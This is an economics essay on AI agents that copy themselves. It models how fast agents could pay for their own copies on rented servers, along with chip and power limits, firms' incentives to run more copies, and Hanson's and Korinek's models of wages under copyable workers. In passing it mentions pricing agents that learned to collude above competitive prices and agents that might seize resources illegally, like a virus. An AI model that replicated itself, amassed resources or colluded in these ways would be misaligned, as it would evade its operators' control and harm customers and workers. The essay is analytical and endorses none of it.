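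An agent that buys hardware reproduces slowly. With $2 an hour left over, it needs 15,000 hours, or about 21 months of continuous work, to save $30,000. That is a realistic price for one chip, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a price of tens of thousands of dollars each. But one chip doesn't have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model. Eight chips would cost $240,000, which would take a single agent nearly 14 years to save. If 15 agents shared a machine and pooled their savings, they could buy another in 11 months, and it could hold 15 more agents.

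Renting is much faster. At $2 an hour, a rented server costs $1,440 for a 30-day month. A parent that earns $3 an hour keeps $1 an hour after rent, so in 1,440 hours, or two months, it can save enough to prepay its child's first month. The child then has to earn its own rent. If every child did as well as its parent, the population would double every two months and grow 64-fold in a year.

Reproduction takes longer if some children fail. If half of them never find paying work, each success costs twice as much, and the parent needs four months to save for it. Pooling savings shortens the time, because the population can start a new copy as soon as its members have saved enough between them. A thousand agents with $1 an hour left over each save $1,440 in about an hour and a half, and if each new agent also contributes its savings, the population doubles in about six weeks.

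These calculations apply to an agent that pays for its own copies. An operator with enough money can rent a thousand servers in one afternoon, without waiting for its existing agents to earn the rent.

### Why the whole population cannot keep that pace

One agent renting another server has no noticeable effect on the price, but if a million agents do it, they compete for the same chips with one another and with everyone else who wants them, so the owners can charge more. Each parent then has less left over each month, and its child's first month is more expensive. If the agent still earns $3 an hour, the reproduction time changes as follows.

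| Rent per hour | Left over per hour | First month's rent | Time to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $1,440 | 2 months |
| $2.50 | $0.50 | $1,800 | 5 months |
| $2.90 | $0.10 | $2,088 | 29 months |
| $3.00 | nothing | $2,160 | never |

A 45% rise in rent, from $2.00 to $2.90, makes reproduction more than fourteen times slower. If competition also lowered the agents' pay, growth would slow sooner.

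High rents encourage companies to build more capacity, which they are already doing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The capacity to run agents has grown faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for computing power. Epoch AI's measure of that capacity accounts for memory and how quickly chips exchange data, which both matter a great deal to agents.

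Even 4.6-fold annual growth in the world's capacity for running agents is slow compared with a population that doubles every two months. Suppose the self-copying agents began with 1% of that capacity and its growth continued at the same rate. They would fill all of it in about 21 months. After that, if each agent needed as much capacity as before, the population could double only about every five and a half months, even if nobody else used any chips.

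AI companies are in a similar position today. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they can increase their computing faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total production once that share is large. It says investment in AI equipment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up production further would require dramatic changes in the economy.

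Memory is one of the tightest constraints on AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on components for the leading AI chips between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. According to a post on 01.me, the three main manufacturers had sold all of their 2026 output of this type of memory by early that year. The post describes advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, as an even narrower bottleneck. Epoch AI's figures give that claim little support, since packaging's share of spending fell from 19% to 15% over the same two years. A memory shortage is a particular problem for agents because they have to keep so much text in memory.

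The chips also need buildings and power. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its capital costs are $35 billion and its power capacity is 1.1 gigawatts. That is $50,000 and about 1.6 kilowatts for the equivalent of each H100, so the $30,000 in the earlier example is less than a chip's full share of the cost of a data centre. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips Epoch tracked needed more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

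Electricity is a small part of an agent's cost. 01.me assumes that each agent uses about 650 watts, including cooling, which costs 6.5 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the price of electricity tripled, an agent that costs $5.40 an hour would cost only 13 cents an hour more. Operators could therefore outbid many other users for existing power, but 01.me estimates that a new power plant takes two to ten years to build.

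## When a firm gains by running more copies

An operator will bid for chips and power to run another instance of an agent only if that instance brings in more than it costs. As economists recommend for any input, the operator adds instances until the last one's extra revenue equals its running cost. Since instances come in whole numbers, the operator stops just before the next one would lose money.

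Suppose each instance at the bug-fixing firm repairs one fault an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. The first ten fix the faults that matter most to customers and bring in $5 an hour each. The next ten fix minor faults worth $3 an hour each, and another ten would mostly correct spelling mistakes in menus, worth $1 an hour each. The firm should run twenty, which leaves it $40 an hour after running costs. With thirty, it would take in $90 an hour and spend $60. The average instance would still earn more than it cost, but the firm would make $10 an hour less than with twenty.

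A firm can follow this rule more closely with software than with staff. Hiring and dismissing people takes weeks, but a firm can start another copy of an agent for a busy afternoon and shut it down that evening.

### Why the next copy earns less

Extra revenue falls partly because the best-paid work runs out and partly because people usually have to check what the agents do. Suppose a reviewer who earns $40 an hour can check twenty repairs in that time. Each instance then takes $2 of the reviewer's time an hour, so its full cost is $4 and the firm should run only ten. If chips and electricity became free, the full cost would fall to $2 and the firm would go back to twenty. It would run all thirty only if nobody had to check their work either.

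The firm also depends on things it can't copy along with the agent, such as customers, access to their code, and the reputation that persuades them to grant that access.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat software production as a series of stages that runs from lines of code to a finished release. Where an agent does the work of a stage and a person checks it, the useful output is

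min(*a*, *φ* × *h*),

where *a* is what the agents produce, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and *φ* is how much a person can review in an hour. Once *a* exceeds *φ* × *h*, another copy adds nothing.

Each stage also combines the output of the stage below with fresh effort. If the output from below grows by a factor *A* and the effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

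[*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much the stage relies on output from the stage below, and *σ* measures how easily more of that output can replace effort. Demirer and colleagues get the best fit to their data on early coding tools with *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, so *ρ* = −3. With these values, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and ten times as much raises it by 59%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by hardly more than that. They call the model highly stylised. The limit would rise if agents also did the reviewing, because an operator could then copy the reviewer too.

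### What rivals add

The bug-fixing firm was too small to affect the price of a repair. A large operator has to consider that more agents mean a lower price. Let the price of an hour of agent work be

*P* = 10 − *Q*,

where *P* is in dollars and *Q* is the number of instances in the whole market, in thousands. Each instance costs $1 an hour to run.

A sole owner earns (*P* − 1) × *Q*, or (9 − *Q*) × *Q*, which is greatest when *Q* is 4.5. It therefore runs 4,500 instances and charges $5.50. Another instance would cost $1 to run, and its work would sell for almost $5.50. But to sell that work, the owner would have to lower the price slightly for all 4,500 existing instances, and that loss would cancel the gain.

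Now suppose two rivals start by sharing those 4,500 instances equally. If one of them adds an instance, the price falls for both, but only half the affected instances are its own. It keeps all of the new revenue and bears half of the loss, so it adds more. Its rival does the same, and they stop when each runs 3,000. With *n* identical rivals, the total is

*Q* = 9 × *n* / (*n* + 1).

| Firms | Instances | Price per hour | Combined profit per hour | Customers' gain per hour |
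|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,500 | $5.50 | $20,250 | $10,125 |
| Two | 6,000 | $4.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Five | 7,500 | $2.50 | $11,250 | $28,125 |
| Very many (perfect competition) | 9,000 | $1.00 | nothing | $40,500 |

The customers' gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this kind of rivalry in 1838. His model assumes that the firms sell identical work and choose their quantities independently, each taking the other's as given. The example also keeps the running cost at $1 however many instances run, although a large enough population would push up the rent on chips. If the firms competed on price, and each could serve every customer who came, two firms would be enough to drive the price down to $1. If they colluded, they could hold the total at 4,500. Collusion may not need a human decision.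 *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites experiments in which independent AI agents that repeatedly set prices learned to keep them above the competitive level.

The example also leaves out the cost of training. Under perfect competition the price covers only the running cost, so no firm could recover what it spent on making a model. Suppose each firm had to spend $30 million a year on training. Three rivals would each earn about $44 million a year before that expense, but four would earn only $28 million each. The market would therefore support three firms, running 6,750 instances between them.

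A model's owner can restrict copying even if other firms run the agents. Suppose many competing operators need the same model, and its owner charges them *f* dollars per instance-hour. Competition sets the price of the work at 1 + *f* dollars, and the operators run 9 − *f* thousand instances. The owner's income, *f* × (9 − *f*), is greatest at a fee of $4.50, which again leaves 4,500 instances running. If the owner published the weights, it could no longer collect the fee, and the number of instances would rise to 9,000. A second developer with an equally good model would also raise the number, because each developer could win operators from the other by charging slightly less.

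Agents may reduce the number of competing firms. Hadfield and Koh point out that many of the usual limits on a firm's size come from people, who communicate slowly, dislike work and need monitoring. A firm that uses agents instead might therefore grow larger. Its agents might also generate training data as they work, which the firm could use to improve every copy. A few very large firms could then run an enormous number of agents in total, but still fewer than a larger number of competing firms would run.

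### Racing for prizes and users

In Cournot's model, a customer buys from both rivals if both are cheap enough, but sometimes only the first firm to finish gets paid. Suppose a customer offers $1,000 to the first firm to fix an urgent fault, each instance assigned to the job costs $1, and a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the instances working on it. A firm without rivals would assign one instance. Two firms would assign 250 each, and five firms would assign 160 each, for a total of 800 instances on one repair.

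Even without a rival, a firm may want several attempts at a hard problem. If an attempt costs $5, succeeds one time in five, and a solution is worth $100, the *n*th attempt adds

100 × 0.2 × 0.8^(*n* − 1)

dollars of expected revenue. The seventh attempt adds $5.24 and the eighth $4.19, so the firm should make seven, which gives it a 79% chance of success. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, and exact copies seldom are. Hadfield and Koh worry that copied agents will make the same mistakes at the same time across the economy, and within one firm the same tendency makes the second copy's attempt less valuable. The firm may do better with seven variants, or with agents built on different models.

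Firms also race to win users before their rivals do. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing AI systems and came to prefer the systems that had answered them correctly. Qwen3, the model that scored best on the questions, received 58% of the queries in the second half of the simulation when it was available from the start, but 36% when it arrived at the halfway point, against the same six competitors. DeepSeek V3.2, a middling performer, received about 12% whether it arrived early or late. A simulation with ten users is weak evidence about real markets.

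A firm that expects early users to stay may sell agent work below cost for a while, and its customers then run more instances than they would at full price. Orosz (2026) reported in *The Pulse* in April that Anthropic had stopped subsidising its plans for large companies, and asked whether subsidies for coding agents could last.

### When restraint is a dilemma

Firms often defend expansion by arguing that a rival would take the market if they held back. The two-firm example can test that argument. A firm that chooses "restrain" runs 2,250 instances, half the sole owner's number, and a firm that chooses "expand" runs 3,000. The table gives one firm's hourly profit.

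| | Rival restrains | Rival expands |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains | $10,125 | $8,438 |
| Firm expands | $11,250 | $9,000 |

The firm earns more by expanding, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both expand and each earns $9,000, when each could have earned $10,125 if both had restrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms' argument is sound here, because a firm that restrains alone earns less than it would by expanding and doesn't stop its rival from expanding. Customers gain when both firms expand, because the price falls from $5.50 to $4.

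The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma if both firms would rather both expand than both hold back. This could happen if a larger supply of agents led customers to reorganise their work around the agents and demand more of them. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. In this case, an executive who blames rivals for the firm's expansion is wrong about the firm's own interests, because the firm would expand even if the rival offered a binding promise to hold back.

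*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game of this type, in which two firms choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A firm earns 2.4 if it alone is unsafe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe, and 0.6 if it alone is safe. In a single round, both firms do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe, but over the whole race an unsafe firm accumulates a risk, *p*, of losing everything. Each firm can expect 59 if both always choose safety and 68 × (1 − *p*) if neither ever does. Once *p* exceeds 9/68, or about 13%, both would be better off safe, yet the unsafe choice still earns a firm more in each round. The game is therefore a deadlock when the risk is below that threshold and a dilemma when it is above.

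Shared damage can change the game in another way. Suppose that if either firm expands, both lose an expected $2,000 an hour, perhaps because an accident would bring strict rules for the whole industry. A firm that expands alone then earns $9,250, less than the $10,125 it would earn if both restrained, so it has no reason to expand unless it expects its rival to. If the rival expands, the firm does better to expand too, earning $7,000 instead of $6,438. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that this kind of game, called a stag hunt, has two stable outcomes, one cooperative and one not, and that the players need trust and assurance to reach the cooperative one. A credible promise of restraint would therefore be enough here, although it would be useless in a deadlock.

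Firms also compete repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety threshold (for example, the state of alignment research) rises at a steady rate. Firms that are level with each other can both pause without a government requiring it if they are only moderately above the threshold, but both race if they are too far above it. The paper is about the speed of research rather than the number of copies, but it gives a reason to doubt that rivalry always rules out restraint.

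### Evidence from software firms

The copying rule depends on extra revenue falling as a firm runs more copies, and software has the best data on whether it does. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work unsupervised. Developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of changes. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

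Some of the rise in activity may have come from developers adopting AI tools when they were already busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. That increase is too small to explain a 180% rise, and the timing of adoption would not explain why the gains are so much smaller for releases than for code.

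More releases also don't necessarily bring more revenue. New apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings for each month's new apps did not rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were poor or users had no time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. In either case, an operator that runs another coding agent to produce an extra app earns very little from that app.

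According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises firms to shrink development teams and move resources to the end of the process, where work is piling up. The same advice follows from the copying rule, since an extra reviewer can be worth more than an extra agent when finished code is waiting for review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that reviewers have accepted. Developers opened an average of 21.2 a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI increased output about 1.5-fold.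 They consider this an upper bound for the industry because the company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The extra $814 bought roughly 18 more pull requests at $45 each, compared with an average of $19 across all of April's pull requests. Under the copying rule, the relevant figure is $45. That estimate is rough because part of the increase in spending reflects a switch from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the data omit, and because not every additional pull request came from AI. The extra spending may still be a bargain if a pull request is worth hundreds of dollars, but the company didn't measure what its pull requests were worth.

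The work of checking also grew, because pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving each reviewer with twice as many. The company responded by letting software do more of the checking. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company reversed changes no more often than before, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, although problems that emerge slowly, such as code that is hard to maintain, wouldn't show up in that figure. If automated review proves good enough, the limit on useful copies will be higher than the earlier data on releases imply.

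Operators don't always follow the rule, partly because the person who starts an agent is often not the one who pays for it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Orosz's newsletter, reports that Meta had an internal ranking of the staff who used the most tokens, and that some employees ran more agents in parallel to climb it. Those agents could raise an employee's rank without bringing in any revenue. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding by April and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per tool.

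Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) spoke to more than 50 business customers for *TokenBudgeting*. They consider the reports about Meta and Uber overstated because they didn't find the same poor incentives elsewhere, but they agree that budgets are now normal. A budget prevents the worst excess, but it is a crude substitute for the rule because it can stop a profitable agent as easily as a useless one.

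### Who keeps what an agent earns

When an operator owns the agent, the operator and its customers split the gain left after the running cost. In the Cournot example, a sole owner keeps two-thirds of that gain, two rivals together keep half, and under perfect competition the customers get all of it. A developer who owns the only good model can take the operators' share through its fee, and owners of scarce chips can take it through rent. If many operators competed but there were only enough chips for 6,000 instances, the work would sell for $4 an hour, and operators would bid up the rent until the chip owners received the $3 above the running cost.

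Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could accommodate agents that make contracts. One is to register every agent to a person or company accountable for whatever it does. The operator could then keep the earnings but would also have to pay for any damage. Expected damages of $1 per instance-hour would double the cost in the example to $2 and reduce the number of instances under perfect competition from 9,000 to 8,000. Hadfield and Koh warn that such liability fits existing law poorly, because courts seldom hold people responsible for actions they could not foresee or control.

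The other way is to make agents legal persons, as companies are. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, and it would need assets that a court could seize. Agents would also take longer to pay for a copy. If the law required each new agent to hold $10,000 against possible claims, a parent that saves $1 an hour would need nearly 16 months, instead of two, to pay for a copy on a rented server.

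Ownership also changes who gains from a copy. An operator collects what every copy earns, but a self-owning agent collects nothing from a copy that also owns itself, and has to compete with that copy for work. A self-owning agent that cared only about its own income would pay for a copy only if the copy owed it something, such as a share of future earnings. The agent would then in effect be the copy's operator, and the usual rule would apply. If agents did multiply as separate owners, each would be a small rival to all the others, and none would have a reason to hold the total at 4,500.

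Hadfield and Koh summarise a more extreme possibility, modelled by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. If some machines tend to multiply faster and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest, the faster ones take over, and eventually the whole economy makes only machines, leaving nothing for people to consume. The result depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, which would be less likely where an operator tracks what each instance costs and earns.

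## Population and wages when workers can be copied

If every operator runs copies until the last one barely pays for itself, pay falls for everyone who does the same kind of work. A customer won't pay a person $40 for a repair that a copy will do for $2. Owners of things the copies need, such as land or power stations, can charge more for them.

Thomas Malthus described a similar process among people in 1798. When wages rise above the cost of living, people have more children, and the extra workers eventually bring wages back down. Economists call the end point, where a worker's income only covers the cost of living, a Malthusian equilibrium. Rich countries escaped it, partly because people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that copying workers would bring this equilibrium back.

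### Copies of a contract lawyer

Hanson's example is an upload (his word at the time for an em) who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with only her memories and skills. She doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Hanson thinks she might agree to the copy if she expects it to find life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

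If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, a lender can pay for the copy's hardware and collect the debt from its wages, so nobody has to give the copy any money. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage falls to about the lowest income that any such upload will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their work, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession.

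Most uploads could refuse these terms without changing the result, because the few who accept can supply the whole market. Copying makes the supply of labour highly elastic, meaning a small rise in the wage brings many new workers. Pay in other professions doesn't stay high for long either, because if no upload knows the trade, a copy can borrow money to learn it.

Hanson expects several things to slow the fall in wages. Uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. Copies of one person think alike, which is a disadvantage in creative work, and new workers need time to learn each job from the people already doing it. For the coding agent, the lowest wage is its running cost.

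### A tenfold fall in running cost

A small model shows how wages, population and output change together. Let output be

*Y* = √(*L* × 100),

where *L* is the number of workers and 100 is the amount of some input that nobody can make more of, such as land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which economists call labour's marginal product. Here it is

*w* = 5 / √*L*,

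so the wage falls as workers become more numerous and each has less land to work with.

At a running cost of 1, operators stop copying at 25 workers. If better chips cut the running cost to 0.1, a copy that earns 1 is very profitable, so operators add more. With 100 workers the wage is 0.5, and with 400 it is 0.25. Copying stops only at 2,500 workers, when the wage has fallen to 0.1.

| Running cost | Workers | Wage | Output | Total wages | Landowners' income |
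|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.1 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Output, landowners' income and total wages all rise tenfold, but a hundred times as many workers share the wages, so each worker's wage falls to a tenth of what it was.

People who do the same work as the copies also earn 0.1. A person who held one of the original 25 jobs and owned nothing would see her income fall from 1 to 0.1. If she also owned an equal share (4%) of the land, her income would rise from 2 to 10.1. She would break even with a 0.4% share.

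Population size depends heavily on the square root in the formula. If labour had an exponent of three-quarters instead of a half, the same fall in running cost would raise the population 10,000-fold and output 1,000-fold. The wage would still fall tenfold, because copying continues until the wage matches the running cost.

Actual wages might not exactly equal the cost of running a copy. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities for an em, a computer emulation of a human brain. He expects this to happen by the time about 1,000 people have been emulated and their ems compete for jobs, and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to the ems' minds.

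### When the copies build the factories

With a fixed amount of land, growth stops once there are 2,500 workers. Growth can continue if workers use factories and machines instead of land, because workers can make more of them. With human workers, building more factories soon brings diminishing returns. If the number of factories doubles from 100 to 200 but there are still 25 workers, output rises by 41%. If operators also copy the workers, so that there are 50, output doubles.

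Suppose a new factory costs 10 units of output and the owners spend all their income on new factories. If a copy costs 1 unit a year to run, the owners earn 25 units a year and add 2.5 factories to their 100. The economy grows 2.5% a year and doubles in about 28 years. If a copy costs 0.1 to run, they earn 250 and add 25 factories, so the economy grows 25% a year and doubles in about three years. The number of copies grows at the same rate as the number of factories, which keeps the wage at 0.1. If engineers keep cutting the running cost, the owners have more to invest and growth accelerates.

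Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds a model with figures closer to those of the real economy. Its growth rate is

*g* = (*a* + *h* × *n* + *m* × *d*) / (1 − *k* − *m*).

General technology improves by 1% a year (*a*), the human population grows by 1.5% a year (*n*), and computer prices fall at a continuously compounded rate of about 35% a year (*d*), halving every two years. The other letters measure how much output depends on human labour (*h* = 0.25), computers (*m* = 0.02) and all other capital (*k* = 0.5). With these figures, output grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years.

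Once machines can do any job, they take over human labour's weight in the formula, so *h* falls to 0 and *m* rises to 0.27. Output then grows 45% a year, doubling about every 18 months. Growth speeds up partly because fast-improving computers matter more and partly because the economy can make more of its own inputs. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, while the number of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months.

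Hanson calls this version conservative because the pace of technological progress stays the same when the economy grows faster. But he also assumes that factories can produce machines instantly and that the machines never wear out. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth keeps accelerating and never reaches a steady rate. Because the results are so sensitive to small changes, the model is better evidence that growth would speed up than of how fast it would become.

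### A doubling every month

Hanson's best-known estimate, that an em economy would double every month, rests on two arguments separate from this model. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes both in his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib. The first starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, a printer could reproduce in about five weeks. The second assumes that the next era will outpace industry by roughly as much as industry outpaced farming, or farming outpaced foraging. That gives a doubling time of a week to a month. Hanson chooses a month as a concrete figure for the rest of the book.

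An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The estimate of monthly doubling assumes that factories could make workers as fast as they make other equipment. It also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, chose that assumption because economists' predictions are most reliable for such markets, but he said he wasn't ruling out regulation or concentrations of power.

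Caplan finds the estimate astoundingly weak and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's growth rate. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules, natural resources, and any crucial task that ems do badly and people have to do at their usual speed. The printer example does omit the supply of other parts and materials, and the years it takes to build a chip factory. The historical argument rests on only two earlier transitions.

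More recent work on robots also suggests a slower start. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of self-replicating robots might double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The version of the paper on Forethought's site describes later stages, ending in nanotechnology, in which the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

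*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) approaches the same problem with government tables of what each industry buys from the others. It estimates how quickly factories, machines and infrastructure could produce more of themselves if labour were free. A revision in May 2026 made the robot and computing sectors more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. Using these tables seems better than extrapolating from a printer, because it counts the steel, electronics and concrete that a new factory needs.

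### Karnofsky's Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky makes a different argument for rapid growth, based on ideas. He imagines a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person. In his account of economic history, people had ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people, who had more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop because richer people no longer had more children. The machine would restore the loop by letting people turn output directly into more adults.

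In his example, 100 people each produce one unit a year. Making another copy takes ten units of output, and the original 100 people's ideas raise productivity by 5% in a year. If the rate of improvement grows in proportion to the population, output rises by 15.5% in the first year, 33% in the ninth and 97% in the fourteenth.

The example includes no land or running costs, so nothing slows the growth. Karnofsky accepts that natural resources would eventually limit growth, but thinks the economy could double every year or month before then. He acknowledges that ideas may become harder to find and that researchers disagree about whether past growth followed the accelerating pattern his argument relies on.

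Copies also have to produce different ideas. Karnofsky suggests that copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could specialise in physics, chemistry and computer science. They would need years of study, but once one copy had been trained in a field, it could be copied to provide more specialists.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews growth models in which fully automated production lets machines replicate themselves. An older version of the paper considers the possibility that such an economy would grow explosively until it ran into limits such as land or energy. It would then look more like the model with a fixed input, where cheaper copies still increase output but continued growth in the number of workers lowers the wage.

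### Agents with needs of their own

In Hanson's growth model, wages are the same whether somebody owns the machines or the machines borrow money for their hardware and repay it. The economist Anton Korinek asks what happens if agents come to control resources themselves. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes his approach, which treats both people and artificial agents as entities that use up scarce resources and contribute work. People need food and machines need electricity, and a machine can use up a growing share of what the economy produces without being conscious.

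In the model in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, each population grows or shrinks according to how much its members receive:

*L*(next period) = *G*(*x*) × *L*(now),

where *x* is the amount each member receives and *G* is the resulting growth factor. The amount that makes *G* equal to 1 is the subsistence level, which keeps the population constant. Suppose that people need 1 unit each and agents 0.1, that they work equally well, and that output follows the square-root formula with 100 units of land. The final population then depends on who owns the land.

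| Landowners | People | Agents | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, before agents exist | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| People, with agents available | 278 | 2,222 | 500 | 0.1 |
| Agents | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

In the first row, people get half their income from wages and half from land. In the second, agents produce most of the output but receive only what it costs to keep them running, and the rest of the output supports almost three times as many people. In the third, the agents own the land and spend its income on more agents, whose competition pushes the wage below the running cost. Each agent survives because half its income comes from land. A person without land would earn 0.05 and need 1. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) concludes that an economy run by machines for machines is possible and would not need people as customers.

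Korinek also proves what he calls the "Iron Law of Population". If machine productivity keeps growing, the human wage and the human population both fall towards zero unless people keep ownership of everything (as in the second row), agents have no use for any of the scarce inputs that people's goods require, or human labour remains essential for something that agents need.

The prediction about the human population is the weaker part of the result, because it assumes that population rises and falls with income. The demographic transition is strong evidence against this assumption for people well above subsistence. If the population in the second row stayed at 100, each person would receive 2.6 units instead of 1. The prediction about wages doesn't depend on how population responds to income.

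Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, compares workers with horses, which worked alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. He also suggests that machines already absorb a large share of output, which he measures by investment (18% of American GDP in 2018). But companies make those investments because they expect to profit, so the figure doesn't show that machines control the money. Agents could gain control of money legally, by saving more patiently or working more productively than people, or illegally, the way a computer virus takes over other people's machines.

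### Work that only people can do

The models so far let a copy replace a person in every job, but some customers may prefer a human nurse, priest or waiter. Hanson allows for this in his growth model by letting human labour keep a weight of 0.05 after machines take over everything else. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and human wages rise with the economy. So even a little work reserved for people can make their wages rise instead of fall, provided that its share of the economy doesn't shrink.

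Machines could also be able to do every job and still leave human wages high. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes a case where people aren't necessary for production, but their work becomes more valuable as machines multiply. For example, let output be

*Y* = *M* + √(*M* × *H*),

where *M* is the number of machines and *H* the number of people. With 100 of each, the human wage is 0.5, and total human wages are a quarter of output. With 10,000 machines and the same 100 people, the wage is 5, although the people's share of output has fallen to 4.5%. A small share of a huge economy can still be a good income.

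Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. It does not guarantee that the weaker party can live on what it earns, as Korinek points out in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*. In the square-root model, for example, people can still find work, but at a wage of 0.1 when they need 1 to live.

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) modelled robots that replace human labour more easily than ordinary machinery does. In the main version of their model, real wages fall at first and eventually rise, but the recovery can take generations, so a worker who loses her income at 40 may gain little from it.

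The disagreement is mostly about whether enough work will remain that people do better than copies or that customers want people to do. If the copies are ems, probably very little will remain, apart from work where customers care that the worker is a biological human. Today's language models still leave many tasks to people, including much of the checking at the bug-fixing firm, so Hanson's result doesn't yet apply to the whole labour market. It can apply sooner to a narrow kind of work that an agent does entirely.

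### Scarce chips and few suppliers

If chips were scarce, operators would run fewer copies. Suppose the economy with 100 units of land had enough chips for only 400 copies. Each copy's work would sell for 0.25, and the chip owners would collect as rent the 0.15 left after the running cost of 0.1. The copies would be no better off, but people who did the same work would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1.

Slow hardware growth therefore delays the fall in wages, and prevents it only if demand for the work grows at least as fast as the number of copies. Caplan's bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt a monthly doubling, but a weaker objection to Hanson's conclusion about wages, which also holds in an economy that has stopped growing.

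A supplier might also choose to limit the number of copies. Hanson suggests that a family of copies could decide centrally how many new ones to make, partly to recover the cost of training the first. In the land model, a family with no competitors would earn the most with 625 copies, each paid 0.2, twice the running cost. Competition would reduce that margin, as it does among firms. Pay would fall to 0.13 with two competing families and to just over 0.105 with ten. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages up.

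### If somebody owns the workers

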